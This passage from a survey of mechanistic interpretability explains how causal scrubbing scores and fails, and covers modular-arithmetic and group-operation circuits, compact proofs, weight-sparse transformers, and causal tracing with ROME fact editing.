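| Also the full output of certain first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| A simplified output of some of those heads instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The value claim nearly holds, but the query claim loses about half of the gap. Testing the whole account gives a loss of about 0.194, closer to the randomized model's loss than to the intact model's. Someone who tested only the keys and values would have thought the account was mostly right.

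First-layer heads often attend to the current token. This changes the token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads have probably adapted to the change. The first revision therefore let the induction heads use the output of every first-layer head, but took those heads' attention patterns from the random text. The induction heads could then rely on where the earlier heads usually attend, but not on how that attention depends on the particular text.

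The second revision allowed for longer matches. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when "Durs" appears again, two tokens in a row match the earlier name. Letting the queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it raised the total to 76%. GPT-2 small's head 5.1 relies more strongly on longer matches and rarely acts after a one-token match.

The third revision concerned first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, for example, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones. Its attention averaged over many texts looks very different, so the earlier revisions had misrepresented it. Leaving such heads and the previous token head intact brought the score to 91%, but it made the hypothesis vaguer because the hypothesis no longer restricted what those heads contribute.

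The last revision made the hypothesis specific again. A first-layer head receives only token vectors, so it produces the same output whether it attends to the current "Democratic" or to another one. The researchers therefore split the output of three such heads into what they would produce if they attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and randomized the remainder when computing the queries. The score was 86%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.167.

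These results show that the two-head mechanism leaves out much of what the heads use to find a match, though they do not overturn it. They are also weaker evidence about the computation than the percentages might suggest, because every node of the interpretation graph in these hypotheses passes on its whole input, and the graph differs from the network's only in the connections it omits. The 86% is therefore evidence about which information reaches the induction heads. In the terms of the number example, it supports a detailed effect claim more than an operation claim.

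### Balanced parentheses

The second case study does attach features to components. It uses a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones, and no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The model classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. The baseline loss here, measured after shuffling the right answers among the strings, is 4.30.

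The researchers first proposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether the two counts are equal, while head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. This hypothesis recovered 88%. They then added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and the score rose to 93%.

The extra check is redundant. A string such as ")(()" has equal counts but fails the depth check, so nobody could have inferred from the task that the model looks at the first parenthesis separately. The old label omitted this check, so the test could run head 2.0 on ")(()" when the reference string was balanced, since both have equal counts. The head would then push the model towards "unbalanced". Correcting the label reduced the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers note that they could not have detected the error from the 88% alone.

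They then specified where the heads get their information. Head 0.0 estimates the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 read this estimate at the first parenthesis. Head 2.1 receives the result of a depth check from every position. The table's version of that second claim corrects for head 0.0 also attending to earlier positions. Without this correction, the score was 77%.

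| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Labels for the three heads | 88% |
| Labels with the first-parenthesis check | 93% |
| Labels, and how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| Labels, and how head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| Labels, and how all three heads get their information | 72% |

More detailed hypotheses permit more replacements, which gives more chances to detect errors. The test of the last hypothesis combines up to 51 different strings in a single run, 42 of them feeding head 2.1.

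### What 72% means

The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than guessing. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 = 0.573

Put into the formula, that constant guess recovers 87%. Of the five hypotheses in the table, only the one at 93% is clearly better.

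One author pointed this out in a comment on the published results and said that they should probably have included the comparison. The author argued that the scrubbed model is very confident, so a few wrong answers greatly increase its loss. Rescaling its outputs to a sensible level of confidence should therefore bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without a very thorough justification.

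The results give the defence some support. When the researchers specified how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, including the direction in which head 0.0 writes its estimate, the scrubbed model's loss was 0.56, about the same as for the constant guess. But it classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with about 74% for always answering "unbalanced". That hypothesis evidently captures something real that the loss doesn't reflect. It is less clear how much the 72% hypothesis captures, and the rescaling was only a suggestion.

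Shuffled answers are a very lenient baseline because they penalize the model's confidence as well as its errors. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model guesses as it does. They warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and can be negative or exceed 100%. The two case studies also use different baselines, so their percentages cannot be compared.

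A large mistake in a hypothesis can have little effect on its score. When the researchers gave head 0.0 a random string, so that heads 1.0 and 2.0 received no useful count from it, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The percentages are good for ranking hypotheses about the same model on the same data, as the correction to the two heads' label shows, but they do not measure what fraction of the model someone understands.

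A few months after publication, one author wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these scores. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but at the scores they had, they could not tell whether an explanation was good enough to use or too incomplete to be worth anything. The author proposed judging an explanation by its uses instead, for example by whether it helps someone construct inputs that fool the model.

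### Errors that cancel

Poor explanations can also score perfectly. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. The method did well on a graph that adds four digits in a particular order. They tried all 24 orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. Swapping the first two digits, which makes no difference to any later step, did not raise the loss.

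Causal scrubbing failed when the model made mistakes. In one example, the inputs are pairs of bits and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ. The model outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and randomizes the first, and the model is still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it mispredicts the model's output for two of the four possible inputs.

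Their other example is a model that does better than chance. It should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry is irrelevant. Randomizing that entry has three possible results:

- Half the time the entry stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and removes the error.
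- A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, which raises the error to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis again scores 100%. Comparing the errors one input at a time would show that the hypothesis is wrong, because the error on each input changes by an average of 1, up or down. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, which researchers at Redwood had also begun to do.

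But if part of a model's behaviour is noise, an explanation that has to match the model on every input must account for the noise too. One commenter on the post defended using the average for this reason. Another objected that a mechanism with no net effect on the test data may still determine how the model behaves on new data. The objection seems right if the explanation is supposed to predict behaviour on new data, and less important if it only has to explain an average score.

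Breaking a correlation can also raise a score. In the parenthesis study, the researchers split the input to head 2.1 into several terms and drew each from a different string. The score rose from 77% to 84%, even though this more detailed hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy. The head had been responding to signs of imbalance that the hypothesis left out, and mixing the terms diluted those signs. The researchers did not count the gain as real. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the replacements that a hypothesis permits. In this case, the adversary would draw all the terms from one string, which would return the score to 77%.

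Omitting a component can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. If a hypothesis leaves out these heads, causal scrubbing randomizes them, which weakens their opposition to the right answer. The remaining heads may then appear to explain all of the model's performance when they explain only the part that pushes toward the right answer.

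### Can it tell two algorithms apart?

Causal scrubbing also has trouble with hypotheses that are true but vague. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that answers a yes-or-no question about two digits, and described it with a different calculation. The two always give the same answer for the digits they used, so the scrubbed loss was zero. A commenter noticed that the calculations agree only if both numbers have the same sign, so the description would have failed on a wider range of inputs.

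Scheurer and colleagues concluded that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour, such as quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list by different steps. A reply in the discussion pointed out that this depends on how the hypothesis divides up the computation. If a single node represents the whole sort, any sorting algorithm will pass. But if the hypothesis breaks quicksort into several nodes, each matched to its own part of the network, a network that uses mergesort should fail. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this was what they had meant.

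The test therefore checks each node's inputs and outputs, but not how the node computes one from the other. If a hypothesis has a single node that outputs the larger of two numbers, a network that compares the numbers would pass, and so would one that uses their sum and absolute difference. If the hypothesis instead has separate nodes for the sum and the absolute difference, the comparing network could fail.

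Extra nodes help only if the data separates the features they stand for. If two features always occur together, they permit the same replacements, and the test cannot show which one a component detects. The test also swaps activations only between inputs whose feature values match exactly, and if a feature is continuous, the dataset may contain no such pair.

Researchers may also replace the network's graph with any other graph that gives the same result on every input, which is useful for splitting a head's output into parts. But a lookup table would also qualify, and a hypothesis about a lookup table gives no information about how the network works. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

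### Stricter and looser than causal abstraction

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) found that causal scrubbing and testing by interchange interventions each accept some explanations that the other rejects, so neither is stricter overall.

Causal scrubbing is a looser test than interchange interventions because it makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. If every node before the output in the interpretation graph just stores the whole input, two different inputs never agree on a node, so the test can replace nothing and this empty explanation gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions can expose it because they include swaps that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing is also looser because it averages the loss before comparing it, while interchange interventions compare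 outputs case by case.

The tree makes causal scrubbing stricter. Suppose node A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output. A then has three routes to the output, and the tree can supply a different input to each. Ordinary swaps can mix only two inputs in this network, because replacing B and C removes the effect of everything before them.

Making many replacements at once also catches errors that single swaps miss. Jenner and colleagues describe a network with five identical components that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10. The network outputs the majority answer. The false hypothesis is that two components check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks the full range, and that the network answers "yes" if at least four checks succeed.

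Swapping any one component between two inputs never reveals the mistake, because the other four real components still outvote it and the hypothesized algorithm gives the same answer. Causal scrubbing reveals it. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and 7 is the reference. The first two components can receive 7 or 18, since both are at least 5, and the next two can receive 1 or 7. Each of these four components therefore gives "yes" only half the time. The fifth must receive 7 and always gives "yes", so the network needs at least two more "yes" votes to answer "yes". This happens with probability 11/16, whereas the intact network always answers "yes" to 7. Newer versions of interchange interventions, which swap several variables at once, also reject the hypothesis.

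Both tests check only the final output, so a hypothesis can pass them even if it includes an invented step that has no effect on the answer. The full definition of causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match, which would rule out such a hypothesis, but checking them requires a way to translate each activation into a value of the hypothesized variable.

### Cost and later use

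The tree also makes causal scrubbing slow. The method visits a node once for every route from it to the output, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. With 20 steps in a row and two routes through each, there would be more than a million routes. By contrast, a single interchange intervention on the ordinary graph takes time proportional to the graph's size. Following only a random sample of the routes would be faster, but Jenner and colleagues do not know whether it would keep the extra strictness.

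Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a later review that few researchers had built on the work. He said this was because the method is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and researchers in the field pay little attention to whether their explanations are faithful. Partly because of the poor scores, Redwood's researchers gave up interpretability within months. Shlegeris now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model, and would rather judge work on a model's internals by how well it performs on practical tasks.

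A reply to the review listed several uses that he had left out, nearly all on toy or very small models, including a check in which published explanations of modular arithmetic held up quite well. Causal scrubbing also helped to inspire ACDC, an automated search for the connections that matter to a behaviour. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat it as one of several methods that causal abstraction can express, along with activation patching and ablation. Its inclusion there does not show how many researchers still run the full test. Its clearest successes remain on models small enough for someone to write down a complete hypothesis.

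## Small systems that can be understood completely

The correct explanation of an engineered device is already known, so researchers can check what a method of study gets right and what it misses. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari VCS games console.

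### The Donkey Kong transistor

The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time by forcing each to stay switched on. With each transistor disabled, they started three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
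| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong but lets the other two games start, calling it "the Donkey Kong transistor" correctly localizes the failure. But the name doesn't explain how the chip runs the game, because no part of the chip is specifically for Donkey Kong. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers, and every game is a list of instructions that uses these parts. The transistor presumably belongs to a part that only Donkey Kong, among the three games, needed before its first frame. Jonas and Kording doubt that such findings would generalize to other games.

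Recording activity was no more informative. The switching rates of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present is directly related to brightness. Better data would not have helped, because they could already observe and control every transistor. They suggest running code that repeats a single arithmetic operation, or looking for an adder, since processors are known to contain them.

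By one standard, we understand a part of a system when we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. Researchers have come close to meeting this standard for a few very small neural networks.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could test all of them. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised these, and much later began to get the remaining pairs right too, a delay researchers call grokking.

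According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats numbers as angles, like the hours on a clock:

1. It turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b into (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the frequency, or how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It combines the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
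3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which happens when c is the right answer. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2.

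| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the lead over the closest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 possible answers and one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 and the correct answer 1, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

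They combined four lines of evidence:

- **Periodic structure.** The network's vectors for the 113 numbers consist almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at six frequencies, and later layers make significant use of five of them. Attention and neuron activations also rise and fall periodically as the inputs change.
- **Weights and activations together.** The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits reduce to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55%. Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gives the sines and cosines of w(a+b) from step 2, which account for 93% to 98% of the variance.
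- **Single neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation.
- **Ablation.** Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowers it by 70%. Keeping only the neuron activity outside the ten directions raises the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

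The second line of evidence is the most specific, because it finds the proposed algorithm's intermediate result where the output weights use it. Nanda and colleagues also came close to the replacement standard. When they replaced the 433 neurons with the quadratic formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%.

They also used the explanation to study training. They removed the five frequencies from the logits at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs, which should rise as the network relies more on the circle and less on memory. The loss rose between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so the network was gradually building the general method before its accuracy on new pairs suddenly improved.

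### Clock and pizza

Similar networks can solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally whatever they are. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm.

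The other network used what they call the pizza algorithm. It starts by averaging the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. The two algorithms give each answer c these scores:

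clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily supply.

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less reliable for some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both give 1, and the clock algorithm gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, it gives every answer a score of 0, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face and their midpoint is the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

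Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two tests. The first compares how the logit responds to a small change in each input's vector. The pizza averages the two vectors, so the response should be the same for both inputs, whereas in the clock the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The second measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a−b, as a share of its variation among all pairs, and this share should be low for the pizza.

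| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to the two inputs | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Share of variation left at a fixed difference | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

Keeping only one circle reduced the constant-attention network's accuracy to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences, as the pizza formula implies. That formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits. The clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed adequate if nobody had tested an alternative. Much of the evidence for the clock, including circular vectors, periodic activations and dependence on a few frequencies, would also fit a pizza network.

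Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with various mixtures of ordinary and constant attention. The networks mostly used the pizza algorithm when the share of ordinary attention was below a threshold, and the clock algorithm when it was above. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Some networks may combine the two.

Even these two algorithms cover only a minority of the networks. Circular vectors appeared in 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) has since proposed a single, more abstract algorithm for the different networks.

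A network can also seem harder to understand than it is because researchers describe it in the wrong coordinates. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime uses all frequencies about equally, and did not attempt a complete explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network adds exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. Exponents are added modulo 6, which reduces 9 to 3, and 3³ is 27, or 6 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size, the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups.

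### Two accounts of the same kind of network

Modular addition and multiplication are both group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations of five objects also form a group, S5, which has 120 elements. Combining two of its elements in a different order can give a different result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two such permutations, a and b. They concluded that the networks use representations, which assign each permutation x a matrix ρ(x) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by

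score(c) = trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is largest when c = ab. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock scores are a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues offered the same kinds of evidence as in the modular addition study. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits and almost all of the variance in the input vectors. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the larger representation raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55, while removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. But the product ρ(ab) made up only 11.3% of the variance in the main group of neurons. The simplest representation, in which the matrices are single numbers, was also the only one for which they worked out how neurons could multiply.

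In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup and found no matrix multiplication except in the same simple case. They concluded that most neurons respond to a narrow fact about the result, such as whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The result does this if the first permutation moves the object from place 5 to some place i and the second moves whatever is in place i to place 1. The network can give the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other, so that the neuron's two inputs cancel exactly when the places match. An active neuron therefore rules out a set of answers, and enough neurons together leave only one answer. These sets are cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one.

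Nearly all the neurons had the predicted stepwise pattern. Removing those that did not left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Stander and colleagues also tested the account with interventions:

- Reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron should do no harm, because they still cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100%.
- Reversing only one input should ruin the method. Accuracy fell to zero.
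- A neuron is inactive whenever its total input is negative, so it misses some of the cases in which the places differ. Replacing this rule with an absolute value should help, and it did lower the loss.

They argued that the earlier evidence mostly fits their account too. For example, the scores would correlate with the trace if the network counted how many cosets c shares with the right answer.

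These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated them on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still favoured it.

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly without explaining how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, each group of neurons uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely rearrange. For the most common representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for every pair of vectors, which makes 25 here. Each of these neurons has both the matrix structure that Chughtai and colleagues found and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues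 found.

This account also explains why networks in the first study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common one.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues based their case for this account mainly on compact proofs, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In this approach, an explanation is scored by how much it shortens a proof that the model is accurate. The proof consists mostly of a computer calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest, while doing no calculation guarantees only 0%. A good explanation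 should allow a much shorter calculation with a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried to understand completely 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends to a number about 3.4 times as strongly as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

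A proof that uses this explanation can skip most of the 16.8 million inputs. One version checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It then uses worst-case estimates to cover the rest. The table gives three of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
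| Use the separate attention and copying steps | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of each step | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation does not match the weights exactly.

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. This avoids a weakness of causal scrubbing, in which errors on different inputs can cancel out. A false explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one.

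The assumption is also the method's main limitation. Every weight matrix contains small deviations that look like noise. They may do little harm in a real run, but a proof must allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, and this allowance grows with each step of the computation. A guarantee may therefore be weak because the proof is crude, even when the explanation is good.

Wu and colleagues turned the rival explanations of the S5 networks into proofs of accuracy and tested them on 100 networks. Their own explanation implies that an idealized version of the network treats all inputs alike, so the proof checks one input and then bounds the difference between the ideal network and the real one. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but 0% for about half. The coset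 explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The matrix explanation did not specify how the neurons multiply, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

Many of the networks without a useful guarantee turned out not to fit the new account. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks. They also accept that the coset account is partly right, since a less pessimistic proof might have given it a better score.

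*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism. Simplicity matters because a copy of the network would pass any test of accuracy alone. McCann met this problem in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which analyses a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. McCann set four numerical standards in advance, but the final description was the trained weights with labels attached, so it met three of them automatically. The fourth compared the network's outputs with those of an exact algorithm, and the network missed that threshold by a factor of 1.74.

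### Training networks to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which made the models easier to analyse. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was mean-ablated. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

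One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark.

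The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another compares that average with a threshold to detect a nested list. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, which failed to close long nested lists correctly. Because the prediction was derived from the mechanism and tested on inputs unlike those used to find it, the result is better evidence for the mechanism than another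 high score on the original task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach from circuits to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

### What carries over to large models

The bracket circuit also helped to predict the behaviour of other models. Gao and colleagues had found the mechanism in a sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test, that the dense models average brackets in the same way, but does not prove it.

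The neurons and directions found in one network do not transfer to another, even when the two differ only in their random starting weights. When McCann used one bracket network to predict the effects of components in others, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, well below the required 0.99. McCann attributes this to a rotation, with the networks storing similar information along different directions in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network did worse on another's activations than predicting their average would have. After a single fitted rotation, it worked almost as well as on the original network. The same held for nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, so a description of one network may be useful for another once researchers have matched their coordinates.

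The methods are harder to transfer. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work for one layer and one task, and they think larger models will require automation. Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even though they had every possible input and well-developed mathematics for the task. Language has no complete list of inputs and no theory for choosing which coordinates to try. Researchers can still read a head's weights, as with copy suppression, but a language model's other layers change what the head receives.

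Weight-sparse models avoid some of these difficulties, but Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models gave a better balance between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

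Researchers have also begun using sparse models to study existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of the dense model at each layer. If the translation is accurate, they can find a readable circuit in the sparse model and test its counterpart in the dense one. The results so far are preliminary.

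## Factual recall and arithmetic in large language models

Ordinary, dense language models recall facts and do simple arithmetic fairly well. Researchers soon identified the layers that matter for each task, but they have had much more trouble working out what those layers compute.

### Causal tracing

A model that has learned where the Space Needle is will continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the source of such answers in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of denoising. It adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), which usually ruins the answer, and then restores one internal state to its normal value:

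indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Tracing an MLP layer usually means restoring several neighbouring layers together, ten of them in an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), so a peak in the results indicates a range of layers more than a specific one.

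Meng and colleagues also held the MLP layers at their noisy values while restoring an earlier state. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which is good evidence that their effect normally passes through the middle MLP layers.

They then proposed that these layers store the facts. Under this hypothesis, a middle MLP layer takes in a vector that identifies the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. Tracing alone cannot establish this, because restoring the MLP outputs at "Needle" would help whether those layers had looked up "Seattle" or had only recognised the name and left the lookup to a later component.

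To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a table that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk = v. The key k\* is the layer's average activation on the subject. An optimiser finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and ROME then changes W so that it returns v\* for k\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

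W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and the value W returned before the edit. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects, whose facts should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

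Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. The edits show that a middle MLP layer can hold an association. But the optimiser builds v\* to produce the desired answer, and a strong new association could override an old one stored elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit.

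### From the subject to the answer

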